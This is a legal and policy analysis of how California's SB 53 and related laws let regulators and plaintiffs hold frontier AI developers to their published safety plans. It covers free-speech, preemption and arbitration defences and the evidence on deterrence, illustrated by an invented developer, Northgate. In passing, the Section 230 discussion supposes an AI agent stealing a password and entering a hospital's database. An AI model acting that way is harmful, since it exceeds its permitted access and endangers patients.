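A regulator, unlike an invited evaluator, can compel a company to produce documents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can subpoena the unredacted text that SB 53 requires a developer to keep. But the state doesn't automatically receive the unredacted framework or system card, so he needs to suspect a problem first. He also has to overcome objections from the company's lawyers. Bonta complains that OpenAI gave him redacted copies even during a formal investigation.

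The EU's AI Office is in a better position because a developer that signed the Code of Practice routinely sends it the full framework. The office can compare the plan with the company's conduct without waiting for an accident. An American plaintiff can't get the office's copy just by asking, and would normally have to get the document from the company.

Federal officials may also have relevant information, because the US government set up a framework in 2026 for testing frontier models. Little about the framework is public, and outsiders can't tell how officials treat the test results. That treatment could decide a later lawsuit. A federal agency can classify a result it owns, but if the company owns the result and has only shared it with the agency, a court can usually make the company produce it.

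The federal government might also try to block a state investigation. In 2006, officials in New Jersey and several other states investigated reports that telephone companies had given customers' records to the National Security Agency. The federal government sued to stop them, and in 2008 Congress prohibited such state investigations. That law doesn't cover AI testing, but it shows that a state attorney general's subpoena may fail when it concerns work a company did for an intelligence agency.

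Congress could demand the redacted passages. After METR published its November assessment, Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A committee could read the passages without releasing them, which might lead to better laws but wouldn't give an injured person anything to use in court.

### Northgate's three possible secrets

Northgate cited national security when it redacted the result showing that its model was above the bioweapons threshold. Whether the families of the people killed at the railway station ever see that result depends on what Northgate meant by "national security".

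Suppose Northgate's executives made the decision themselves. The families sue in California, citing independent tests of the version on sale to allege that the model was above the threshold. Northgate objects that the result is a trade secret. The judge reads the page and orders Northgate to give it to the families' lawyers and one approved biologist. The jury learns that test subjects did far better with the model than without it. The judge seals the description of the task because it might help another attacker.

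The attorney general could also allege a violation of SB 53. Northgate had good reason to hide the task, but it could have published the sentence "this model is above our threshold" without telling anyone how to carry out the task. The redaction was wider than necessary, and it hid the fact that Northgate's promise of an outside test applied to this model.

Suppose that a federal laboratory wrote the test and the government classified the result, so Northgate could not have published it. The head of the responsible department files a formal claim to keep it secret, and the judge accepts the claim. The families can't use the test figures, but their biologist can measure the model's effect with a different task. Northgate may say that it can't defend itself without the classified result. The judge would then have to decide whether that result would support a valid defence, or Northgate was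 using the government's secret to escape a case it would otherwise lose.

In a third version, Northgate had adapted the model for the Defense Department under a contract that barred it from releasing test data, though nothing was classified. SB 53 would excuse the redaction if publishing the result strictly conflicted with that contract. It would excuse Northgate from the outside test only if the contract also prevented one. The contract did not require Northgate to sell the model to the public before anyone outside the company had checked its safeguards.

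## Can free-speech or federal law defences block these suits?

A free-speech defence could invalidate parts of California's SB 53, but it would do little against suits over false statements or physical injuries. No federal law yet overrides SB 53, though members of Congress have proposed bills that might. Arbitration clauses are a more immediate obstacle for ordinary customers, but they don't bind the state or people who never used the product.

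### Forcing a company to publish and punishing it for a falsehood

SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and forbids them to mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The First Amendment protects a company much more when a state forces it to speak than when a state punishes it for misleading customers. Commercial speech, which is roughly what a business tells buyers about its products, has no constitutional protection if it is misleading.

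A developer might therefore argue that its framework belongs to a public debate about AI and isn't commercial speech. Nike made a similar argument. In the 1990s critics accused its suppliers of mistreating factory workers in Asia, and Nike defended itself in press releases and letters to newspapers and universities. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and False Advertising Law, alleging that Nike's statements were false. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's supreme court held 4–3 that the statements were commercial speech, because a seller was making factual claims about its own operations to likely buyers. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but then dismissed the case, and Nike settled.

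A developer that tells business customers it tests every model before release is in much the same position. An essay by its chief executive arguing that people exaggerate the danger of extinction has more protection, because it is an opinion on a public question. SB 53's ban on misleading statements could cover both, but a judge would be more willing to enforce it against the claim about testing.

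The First Amendment doesn't stop a plaintiff from using a company's words as evidence. In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), a criminal case, the Supreme Court said courts may use a person's speech to prove motive or intent. Families suing for negligence can therefore quote a risk report to show what the company knew, even if the report is protected speech.

California also has a procedural defence, the anti-SLAPP law, which protects people from lawsuits meant to silence them. A defendant can ask the judge to strike a claim that arises from its speech on a public issue. Discovery then normally stops, and the plaintiff must show early on that she will probably win. If she can't, she pays the defendant's legal fees. These rules could badly hurt a private plaintiff who needs a company's files to prove that its safety statement was false. The law exempts enforcement suits by the attorney general,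 many suits over sales claims and some public-interest cases.

Developers have also argued that a chatbot's answers are protected speech, which would threaten negligence suits over those answers. In Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, the federal judge said in May 2025 that she was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage. The argument would be even harder to make for an agent that breaks into someone's servers.

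### The tests for compelled disclosure

Courts use three main tests when a company challenges a law that makes it publish something.

| Test | Where it applies | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures about a product or service | The disclosure reasonably relates to a substantial interest and isn't unduly burdensome |
| *Central Hudson* | Other rules about commercial speech | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary |
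| Strict scrutiny | Compelled speech that isn't commercial | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

The test a court applies often decides the case. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, write that most disclosure laws survive the *Zauderer* test but that laws rarely survive strict scrutiny.

The lenient test comes from a 1985 case about Philip Zauderer, a lawyer in Ohio. He advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to disclose this, because he had only a weak free-speech interest in omitting a plain fact.

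Courts have since become less predictable. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that required pregnancy centres opposed to abortion to post notices about state services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer*'s lenient test, partly because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". Companies can now argue that even a factual disclosure is too controversial for that test.

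The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, went further in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required social media companies to report how they handled content such as hate speech and misinformation. The court applied strict scrutiny and blocked those requirements, although it suggested that a state could make a company disclose its existing moderation policies. It also blocked a law requiring online businesses to report on their products' risks to children, because the businesses would have to "opine on" harmful content. Those reports would have gone to the attorney general in confidence, so a reporting requirement can be blocked even if the reports are not made public.

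California's climate laws raise the same question in a less political form. One requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and the other their financial risks from climate change. A federal judge refused to block either law in August 2025. That November, the Ninth Circuit blocked enforcement of the financial-risk law, but not the emissions law, while an appeal continued. The court gave no reasons, so its order is weak evidence of how it views risk reports in general, though the order is consistent with a distinction between measuring something and predicting its consequences.

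### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

The most important AI case on compelled disclosure concerns training data, not safety plans. California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The law lists 12 topics the summary must cover, including where the data came from, whether it includes copyrighted or personal information, and when the developer collected it.

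Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued over California's training data law on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The company called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argued that California was compelling it to speak, taking its property by exposing trade secrets, and enforcing a law too vague to follow.

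Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. He reasoned that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they helped people choose between models, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). For example, someone who wants medical answers may want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. xAI argued that California's real aim was to root out bias and influence its models' output. The judge replied that the language about bias came from a labour group that supported the bill, and that nothing in the law regulated models' output.

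He was inclined to consider the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but he didn't apply *Zauderer*. The Supreme Court has mostly used that test for misleading advertising, so he chose the stricter *Central Hudson* test. He thought xAI had "a distinct possibility" of eventually winning under *Central Hudson* but had not shown that it probably would. California might still have to prove that the summaries help consumers and that it could not achieve the same thing by requiring less disclosure.

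On appeal, xAI argues that the only interest California offered was "consumer curiosity", and that this isn't enough to justify the law. It says the judge relied on speculation that the state might find a better justification later (MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court*, 2026). The company wants the court to apply strict scrutiny. California answers that informing the public is "an important governmental interest" (Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*).

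The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, with 28 scholars and civil society groups, filed a *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) supporting California. The brief compares the summaries to ingredient labels and asks the court to apply the *Zauderer* test. It relies on *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit treated drug companies' reports to Oregon as commercial speech, even though the companies wrote them only because the law required it. A summary by the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), adds that xAI has already complied without apparent harm to its business.

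xAI again asked the court to reverse the ruling on 18 November, and the court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The case could affect SB 53 even though xAI hasn't challenged that law in it. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad ruling for xAI on free speech could also endanger SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A ruling on vagueness or trade secrets would be less of a threat, and SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets anyway. Supporters of the law told Transformer that they expect California to win.

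### Is a catastrophic-risk assessment a fact or an opinion?

Most of what SB 53 makes developers publish is factual, such as whether an outside evaluator tested the model. A framework is also the company's own policy, much like the moderation policies that the Ninth Circuit suggested a state could make companies disclose. The comparison isn't perfect, because SB 53 requires a large developer to write a framework even if it doesn't have one.

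The requirement to publish summaries of risk assessments is harder to defend. A summary can include facts, such as "Test subjects succeeded 45% of the time", but also judgments about the future, such as "The remaining risk of catastrophe is very low", which experts can dispute even when they read the same evidence. A developer could argue that California is making it give an opinion, as the state did with the reports on risks to children. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue.

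California could reply that SB 53 lets developers reach their own conclusions, so a developer that thinks its model is harmless can say so. By contrast, another state law made businesses warn that the weedkiller glyphosate could cause cancer, and the Ninth Circuit ruled against that warning because scientists disagreed about the risk. A developer's assessment also concerns its own product, whereas the social media companies had to discuss what other people wrote.

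But the state has a weaker argument that safety disclosures help customers choose. Judge Bernal thought the training-data summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose a model. Many of the people SB 53 protects will never buy a model, so a court may doubt that a bioweapons assessment is commercial speech. California would do better to emphasise business customers, such as hospitals and banks, that consider catastrophic risk when they choose a supplier.

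The factual parts of SB 53 therefore have a good chance of surviving, while the required assessments are more vulnerable. If a court struck down the assessment requirement, it could leave the rest of the act in place.

### Executive Order 14365

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, a rule called preemption. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aims to replace state AI rules with a national policy. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones by 11 March 2026. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, although it is doubtful that Congress gave that agency power over AI safety.

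An executive order directs federal officials but can't cancel a state law, so OpenAI couldn't defeat a California claim just by citing the order. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* points out that creating the task force didn't change any company's duties. The government still has to sue and persuade a judge that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or a law Congress passed.

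The administration has used this approach against Colorado. In April 2026 xAI sued to stop a Colorado law that required companies to prevent discrimination by AI systems. The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, arguing that the law would force companies to discriminate by race and sex (Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law*, 2026). Colorado's was the only state law the president named in his order, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), and the state has since revised it.

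That argument doesn't fit SB 53, which has no provisions on race or sex. In *The Coming AI Preemption War*, the law firm Manatt expects the government to argue instead that SB 53 compels speech. The government could also argue that California is regulating interstate commerce. But in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from farms that confined pigs too tightly, even though most of those farms were in other states. As of early December 2026, the Justice Department does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

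### The FTC's theory of preemption

In its July 2026 proposal on AI accuracy, the FTC also tries to override state laws. The agency admits that Congress didn't expressly preempt state law in the Federal Trade Commission Act, but argues that a state law is still invalid if obeying it would make a company deceive its users. Its main example is Colorado. If a developer quietly changes a model's answers to avoid liability for discrimination there, the FTC says, users may not get the accurate answers they expect.

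Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) predicts that states will argue that transparency and risk-management laws can coexist with honest disclosure. That seems right for SB 53. When a model refuses to help a user make a nerve agent, the user can see the refusal and isn't deceived. A safeguard that secretly gave wrong answers would be closer to what the FTC objects to, but a company could avoid deceiving anyone by disclosing that it uses such safeguards, and SB 53 already requires large developers to describe their safeguards.

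The FTC might still argue that a state law is an obstacle to federal policy even when a company can obey both, but courts don't have to accept the agency's view. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's statement that its drug-label rules overrode state injury suits. The FTC's proposal is therefore a weak defence against a suit over a safety plan.

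### What Congress could do

Congress can override state law directly. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft combined federal rules on transparency, incident reports and whistleblowers with a three-year limit on state laws.

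They introduced a revised version in July as the FRONTIER Act. Capitol Releases reports that it would require the largest developers to publish frameworks, accept independent audits and report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. The revised bill would also preempt less state law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill would still override state safeguards and would give whistleblowers no way to report violations.

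In September, senators were discussing a different bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block the release of unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters). The senators also wanted to override state AI laws, but they had not published the bill's text. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

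The effect of preemption would depend heavily on the clause's wording. A clause that displaced only state rules on frontier AI frameworks would override most of SB 53 but probably leave negligence and consumer law intact. A clause covering any state requirement "related to" AI safety might threaten negligence and consumer claims as well.

Even a fairly broad clause overriding state law may leave deception claims intact. In *Altria v. Good* (2008), smokers in Maine said a tobacco company had misled them by calling its cigarettes "light". Congress had barred states from imposing their own smoking-and-health rules on cigarette advertising, but the Supreme Court let the suit continue, by five votes to four, because the smokers relied on a general duty not to deceive. An AI customer could make the same argument unless Congress clearly ruled it out.

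A federal law could also help plaintiffs. The audits in the FRONTIER Act would produce the kind of independent evidence that was lost when California's legislature removed the audit requirement from SB 53. A federal duty of care might strengthen negligence claims, if Congress let injured people rely on it.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. So people usually can't sue a social network over a user's defamatory post. Section 230 gives an AI developer little protection against a suit over its safety plan, because the developer wrote the plan itself.

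Yolo, the defendant in *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), made an app for anonymous messages and told users that it would identify and ban anyone who harassed others. After a 16-year-old user died by suicide, his family and other users alleged that Yolo had never kept this promise. The Ninth Circuit let them sue for misrepresentation because that claim rested on Yolo's own promise. It rejected their claims that the app's anonymous design was defective because those claims would have held Yolo responsible for other people's messages.

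Section 230 can restrict some negligence claims, though. In Barnes v. Yahoo, the court allowed the claim based on an executive's promise but held that Section 230 barred the claim that Yahoo had negligently failed to remove the posts after undertaking to do so. An AI company could raise that defence if its service merely passed on what a user had written.

A Section 230 defence is less likely to succeed when the model wrote the harmful text. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said it doesn't protect the output of generative AI. A company might reply that its model was summarising someone else's website, which would be a closer case. Section 230 looks irrelevant when an agent has stolen a password and entered a hospital's database.

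### Arbitration and class waivers

Customers who sign up for an online service often agree to take disputes to a private arbitrator and not to join a class action. OpenAI's American consumer agreement has included both terms. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a federal law favouring arbitration overrode California's rule against many such class waivers. Few people would go to arbitration over a $20 subscription, so these terms can end a deception claim that is only worth bringing for thousands of customers together.

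The customer must have agreed to the terms. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports that a California judge refused to enforce xAI's choice of court because the sign-up and chat screens didn't give clear enough notice of the terms. A customer could make the same objection to a hidden arbitration clause, though that ruling didn't concern arbitration. Children can also generally cancel their contracts.

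In *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a clause that barred a customer from asking any court or arbitrator for an order protecting the general public. A Californian subscriber could therefore still seek an order against false safety advertising, even if they had to arbitrate their claim for money.

Arbitration clauses don't bind people who never accepted them, such as the victims of an attack or an advocacy group that has no account. They also don't stop the government from suing. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court let a federal agency sue an employer even though the worker it was helping had agreed to arbitrate. Attorney General Bonta can likewise sue OpenAI even if its customers have agreed to arbitrate. Arbitration clauses are more likely to block suits by a developer's employees, who may have signed an arbitration agreement along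 with their employment contract.

Shareholders may face the same problem. For years, the SEC discouraged companies from going public with rules that forced shareholders to arbitrate. In September 2025 it said that such a rule would no longer affect whether it let an offering go ahead. If Anthropic's shares fell to $74.70 because of a false prospectus, someone who had bought 100 at the $83 offer price would have lost $830. She might join a class action to recover that, but wouldn't pay lawyers and experts to prove her case alone.

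Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, changed its corporate law the same year. Companies incorporated there must now generally let shareholders bring this kind of claim in at least one Delaware court, which appears to rule out compulsory arbitration. Companies incorporated elsewhere may have more freedom to require it. The SEC can still sue over a false prospectus in either case.

### Northgate without SB 53

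Suppose the Ninth Circuit holds that California can't make developers publish safety plans, and SB 53's duty to follow the plan becomes unenforceable too. The attorney general could no longer fine Northgate for skipping the outside test it promised. The biosecurity charity could no longer use SB 53 in its UCL claim. Northgate's employees would lose the act's special protection, but California's general whistleblower law would still cover them.

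The other plaintiffs keep most of their claims. Northgate chose to tell the public that an outsider would test its model, so the attorney general can still sue for deception, and the charity can try suing under the False Advertising Law. The hospital can sue for misrepresentation, although its purchase agreement may require arbitration. The families of the people killed at the railway station can sue for negligence and use the framework as evidence, but they can't cite a violation of SB 53 as proof of carelessness. Investors can sue over the prospectus because their rights come from federal law.

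If Congress had overridden SB 53 instead, the state-law claims would depend on how broadly it wrote the override. In either case, a new federal law might require Northgate to keep publishing its plan. Without that requirement, Northgate could take the plan off its website before releasing its next model. People injured by that model could still sue, but they would have no published promise of an outside test to show the jury.

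## Does the threat of a lawsuit change what developers do?

The threat of a lawsuit is most likely to keep a developer to its safety plan when the company could lose far more than California's $1 million fine and expects someone to notice a breach. The threat may also change what the company writes. Research on shareholder suits suggests that companies at risk of being sued give more warnings and fewer optimistic forecasts. AI developers might likewise report risks more frankly but make weaker promises. No study appears to have measured the effect on AI developers.

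### The arithmetic of deterrence

Economists usually treat deterrence as a comparison of costs. A company that cared only about money would depart from its plan if

G > p × S

G is what the company gains by departing from the plan, p is the chance that someone catches the departure and wins in court, and S is the sum the company would then pay. Executives may also care about safety, their reputations or obeying the law for its own sake. The formula shows only how much the penalty adds to those motives.

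SB 53's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, about 0.001% of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised in its share offering. Anthropic could easily pay that, but whether a fine deters a developer depends on how it compares with what the developer gains from the violation. If the outside test that Northgate skipped would have cost $3 million, including the delay, Northgate would have saved money by skipping it even if it had been certain to pay the fine.

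A developer that skips a test might not be fined. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the attorney general learns of the skipped test, a 50% chance that he then sues and a 40% chance that he wins. The chance of a fine is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6%, so if the fine is $1 million, the expected fine is $60,000. If skipping the test saves the developer $3 million, the fine would have to exceed $50 million to make skipping it unprofitable.

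Delay can cost a larger company much more. Mowshowitz, citing Bloomberg, gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. If holding back a model for a week cost the company 5% of that week's revenue, it would lose about $64 million in sales, or $7 million in profit at its reported operating margin of 11%. Anthropic tells investors that delaying or withholding a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

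Other lawsuits can make S much larger. If Anthropic's shares fell 10% below their offer price because of a misleading prospectus, investors could recover up to $8.1 billion. A 1% chance of paying that is an expected cost of $81 million, which is more than the week's lost sales. A court can also deter a company without awarding damages, because an order blocking a release removes the gain. For a company of Anthropic's size, SB 53's fine is therefore probably the weakest financial reason to follow the plan.

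### Getting caught, and how long it takes

California has no routine way to find out whether a developer followed its framework. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that the state may enforce SB 53 "only in fairly egregious cases."

Much therefore depends on insiders, who have good reasons to stay quiet. SB 53 protects employees who report violations, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the act doesn't protect contractors or outside evaluators, although developers often use contractors to test their models. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating against an employee. The employee can also sue, but Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, expects the act's unclear definitions and remedies to make these suits long and expensive.

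Even a successful suit may come too late to affect the model that prompted it. *Does litigation change managers’ beliefs about the value of voluntarily disclosing bad news?* (Billings et al., 2021) examined 654 shareholder suits over earnings disclosures. Courts dismissed about half of them, after almost two years on average. The others took nearly four years to resolve, and the median settlement was $9.5 million. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and by September had moved on to Astra, its first model at the Critical threshold.

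A company may give little weight to a judgment four years away if it thinks its survival depends on the next model. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its AI research. A preliminary injunction could arrive much sooner, but judges are cautious about granting one before trial.

### When the damage exceeds what the company can pay

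A company can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of damages weakens as the possible disaster grows. Suppose Northgate's $3 million test would cut the chance of a $10 billion attack by one in 1,000, preventing $10 million in expected harm. If Northgate could pay victims only $2 billion before going bankrupt, the test would save it $2 million in expected damages. It would be cheaper for Northgate to skip the test, even if victims were certain to win in court.

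The largest developers can afford larger judgments. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, though it had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. Anthropic could probably survive a $10 billion judgment. But a pandemic could cost trillions, and once a developer's liability exceeded what it could pay, a worse disaster would cost its shareholders nothing more.

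Companies normally insure themselves against large judgments, but insurers are becoming wary of AI. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked US regulators to let them exclude AI risks from corporate policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to any claim that results from using AI in any form. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers are also narrowing their cover for directors and officers, the people shareholders would sue for ignoring a safety warning.

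Developers already have trouble buying enough insurance. EconoFact cites a 2025 report that OpenAI could not buy as much as it might need for future lawsuits, and says some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

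Going without insurance could make a developer more or less careful. It has to pay judgments itself, which gives it more reason to be careful as long as it can pay. But it has no insurer to inspect its safeguards or charge it more for skipping a test. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear operators that found thorough risk-management records can make insurance easier to get. An AI insurer could similarly ask for proof that a developer follows its framework, but EconoFact notes that insurers don't yet have enough reliable data on AI incidents to predict losses.

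### Do companies say less after a lawsuit?

Critics of these suits argue that companies will respond by promising less. A developer that writes "we will commission an outside test" can be held to it, so it could instead write "we may consider outside testing", which carries little legal risk.

Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009), in *Shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior*, offer some of the best-known evidence for this worry. They compared what companies disclosed before and after 827 class actions filed between 1996 and 2005, and found that companies were less likely to forecast their earnings or hold conference calls about them after a suit. When companies did issue forecasts, they looked less far ahead and gave wider ranges. These forecasts were as accurate as before, so the companies had not simply become worse at predicting.

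But companies that get sued have usually just had bad news, and might have become more cautious even without the suit. In a published response, *Discussion of ‘shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior’*, Lowry (2009) accepted that disclosure fell but questioned how to interpret the fall.

Billings and colleagues later compared sued companies with similar companies that had not been sued, and separated good news from bad. The total number of forecasts again fell, but only forecasts of good or neutral news became rarer and later. The sued companies warned of bad news earlier and more often, and many that had never issued forecasts started to. This was a sensible response, because investors had mostly sued over a company's failure to warn them in time.

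Researchers can also study the threat of a suit separately from the experience of one. *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (Houston, Lin and colleagues, 2019) uses a 1999 Ninth Circuit decision that unexpectedly made it harder to sue companies for securities fraud in California and eight other western states. The study matched 467 companies in those states with similar companies elsewhere and followed both groups from four years before the decision to four years after.

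Western companies said less once suits became harder to bring, the opposite of what we would expect if lawsuits silence companies. Three years after the decision, they issued an average of 2.5 earnings forecasts a year, compared with 3.5 for companies elsewhere, although the two groups had been about equal beforehand. The pattern reversed after 2007, when the Supreme Court set a more uniform standard nationwide, according to the American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019). The effect was concentrated in forecasts of bad news.

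By contrast, *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018) found that companies issued more forecasts and longer discussions of their business after state laws made it harder for shareholders to sue directors on a company's behalf. The type of lawsuit may explain the difference. Shareholders often bring class actions over late warnings, which gives managers a reason to warn them early. A suit on the company's behalf can concern almost any decision by its directors, so every extra disclosure might give the plaintiffs something to use.

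### Do the warnings get better?

*Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2016) studied risk warnings, which are closer to AI safety documents than earnings forecasts are. From 1996 to 2005, American companies could choose whether to include risk factors in their annual reports, and including them helped protect the companies' forecasts from lawsuits. The SEC then required risk factors for most public companies.

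The researchers compared 181 companies at high risk of a lawsuit with 112 at low risk. In the high-risk group, the median length of the warnings grew from 265 words in 1996 to 6,602 in 2010. In the low-risk group, it stayed below 600 words until the SEC's rule, then rose sharply. Even then, low-risk companies typically wrote less than half as much as high-risk ones.

To see whether companies were just copying last year's text, Nelson and Pritchard counted the three-word sequences that the two years' warnings had in common:

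resemblance = sequences in both texts ÷ sequences in either text

On a similarity scale where identical texts score 1, the median was about 0.61 for companies at high risk of being sued and 0.77 for those at low risk, so the high-risk companies revised their warnings more. While publishing risk factors was voluntary, the high-risk companies' warnings also gave investors more information about how volatile the shares would be. That difference disappeared once all companies had to publish them.

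A company that fears a lawsuit may therefore write more useful warnings, but companies that don't fear one won't say much that is useful unless the law requires it. Companies also seem to keep warnings once they have added them. *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (Nelson and Pritchard 2007), an earlier version of the study, found that companies added cautionary language when the risk of a suit rose but didn't remove it when the risk fell.

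The evidence is mixed on whether the threat of a lawsuit makes warnings easier to understand. Nelson and Pritchard found that companies at high risk of being sued wrote more readable ones, but Ganguly, Ganguly and colleagues (2021), in *Shareholder Litigation Risk and Readability of Corporate Financial Disclosures*, concluded that this risk discourages readable writing. Some managers also try to hide bad news. Furchtgott and Partnoy, in *Disclosure Strategies and Shareholder Litigation Risk*, found that some companies announced accounting corrections together with other news to reduce the risk of a suit. A developer could similarly bury a failed safety test in a 300-page system card.

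Climate claims provide an unusually direct example of companies withdrawing public statements. In June 2024 Canada began requiring companies to have proper evidence for environmental claims about their business. The Pathways Alliance, a group of large oil sands producers, promptly removed the content from its website and said the new law was the reason. The public lost some information, though the companies may not have been able to support some of the claims they removed.

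### Would AI developers promise less?

If AI developers behave like the companies in these studies, lawsuits should lead them to publish more warnings and fewer confident statements such as "our safeguards are adequate." That would be a reasonable trade for investors. The public might do worse, because it needs developers to keep firm promises as well as admit to dangers. Unlike an earnings forecast, a promise to test a model can change what the company does.

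Saying nothing is also less of a legal risk for a developer than for a company with disappointing earnings. Investors find out about poor earnings within months and may sue because the company didn't warn them. If a developer never promises an outside test, the public may never learn of a problem the test would have found.

SB 53 limits how much a large developer can leave out of its published safety plan, but a cautious lawyer could still cover all ten subjects the act requires while removing any promise the company might regret. Developers can cut back their voluntary documents more easily, and these contain some of the firmest promises, such as OpenAI's commitment to halt development at the Critical threshold.

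No public evidence shows that fear of a lawsuit played a part in Anthropic's decision to withdraw its pause commitment in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect. The company gave competition as its reason, and it had been loosening its policy since 2024. xAI dropped its specific thresholds before the governor had signed SB 53, and OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law.

Internal emails could show whether the threat of a lawsuit changed what a particular company did. A statistical study would be much harder because there are so few developers. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only two companies publicly known to have trained a model large enough for SB 53 to apply. Of the two, it identified only OpenAI as having enough revenue to need a framework. Anthropic had also published a framework to comply with the act, but even three companies are far too few for a comparison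 like the one with 467 matched pairs.

### Which reforms would help?

Legislators could stop developers from promising less by setting minimum content for safety plans. ARI points out that under SB 53 a company could in effect write that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. A law could instead require certain tests before release, or safeguards that meet a stated standard. The SEC's rule on risk factors suggests that a requirement changes the behavior of companies that lawsuits don't affect.

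Choosing the requirements is difficult. A test that is useful this year may be trivial for next year's models, and companies may treat the legal minimum as all they need to do. ARI would let a government agency update the standards, which would help if the agency had enough expert staff. Requirements about conduct, such as running a test, would be less vulnerable to a free-speech challenge than requirements to publish opinions about risk.

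Independent audits would make it much more likely that someone notices a broken promise, and would give a company evidence that it had kept its promises. Kierans and colleagues argue that outside checks on aviation software have helped the industry innovate by making liability more predictable. But an auditor that depends on the developer's fees may be lenient, and even an honest one can be deceived, as Vale's dam inspectors allegedly were. An audit also achieves little if the framework is too vague to break.

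Larger penalties are simpler to enact. The European Union's maximum fine, 3% of worldwide annual turnover, would be about $1 billion if applied to Anthropic's revenue for just the first nine months of 2026. But a larger fine for breaking promises also gives companies more reason not to make them, so it could backfire unless the law also set minimum content for the plans. It would also do little good if the state rarely caught companies breaking their promises.

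Penalties and audits work best together. In the invented example of Northgate's $3 million test, an annual audit raises the chance that Northgate is caught and loses in court from 6% to 60%.

| Rule | Chance of losing | Maximum fine | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as enacted | 6% | $1 million | $60,000 |
| Larger fine only | 6% | $10 million | $600,000 |
| Annual audit only | 60% | $1 million | $600,000 |
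| Both | 60% | $10 million | $6 million |

Only the last rule makes it cheaper to run the test than to skip it. Early drafts of SB 53 came close to that rule, with outside audits and a $10 million fine for the worst violations.

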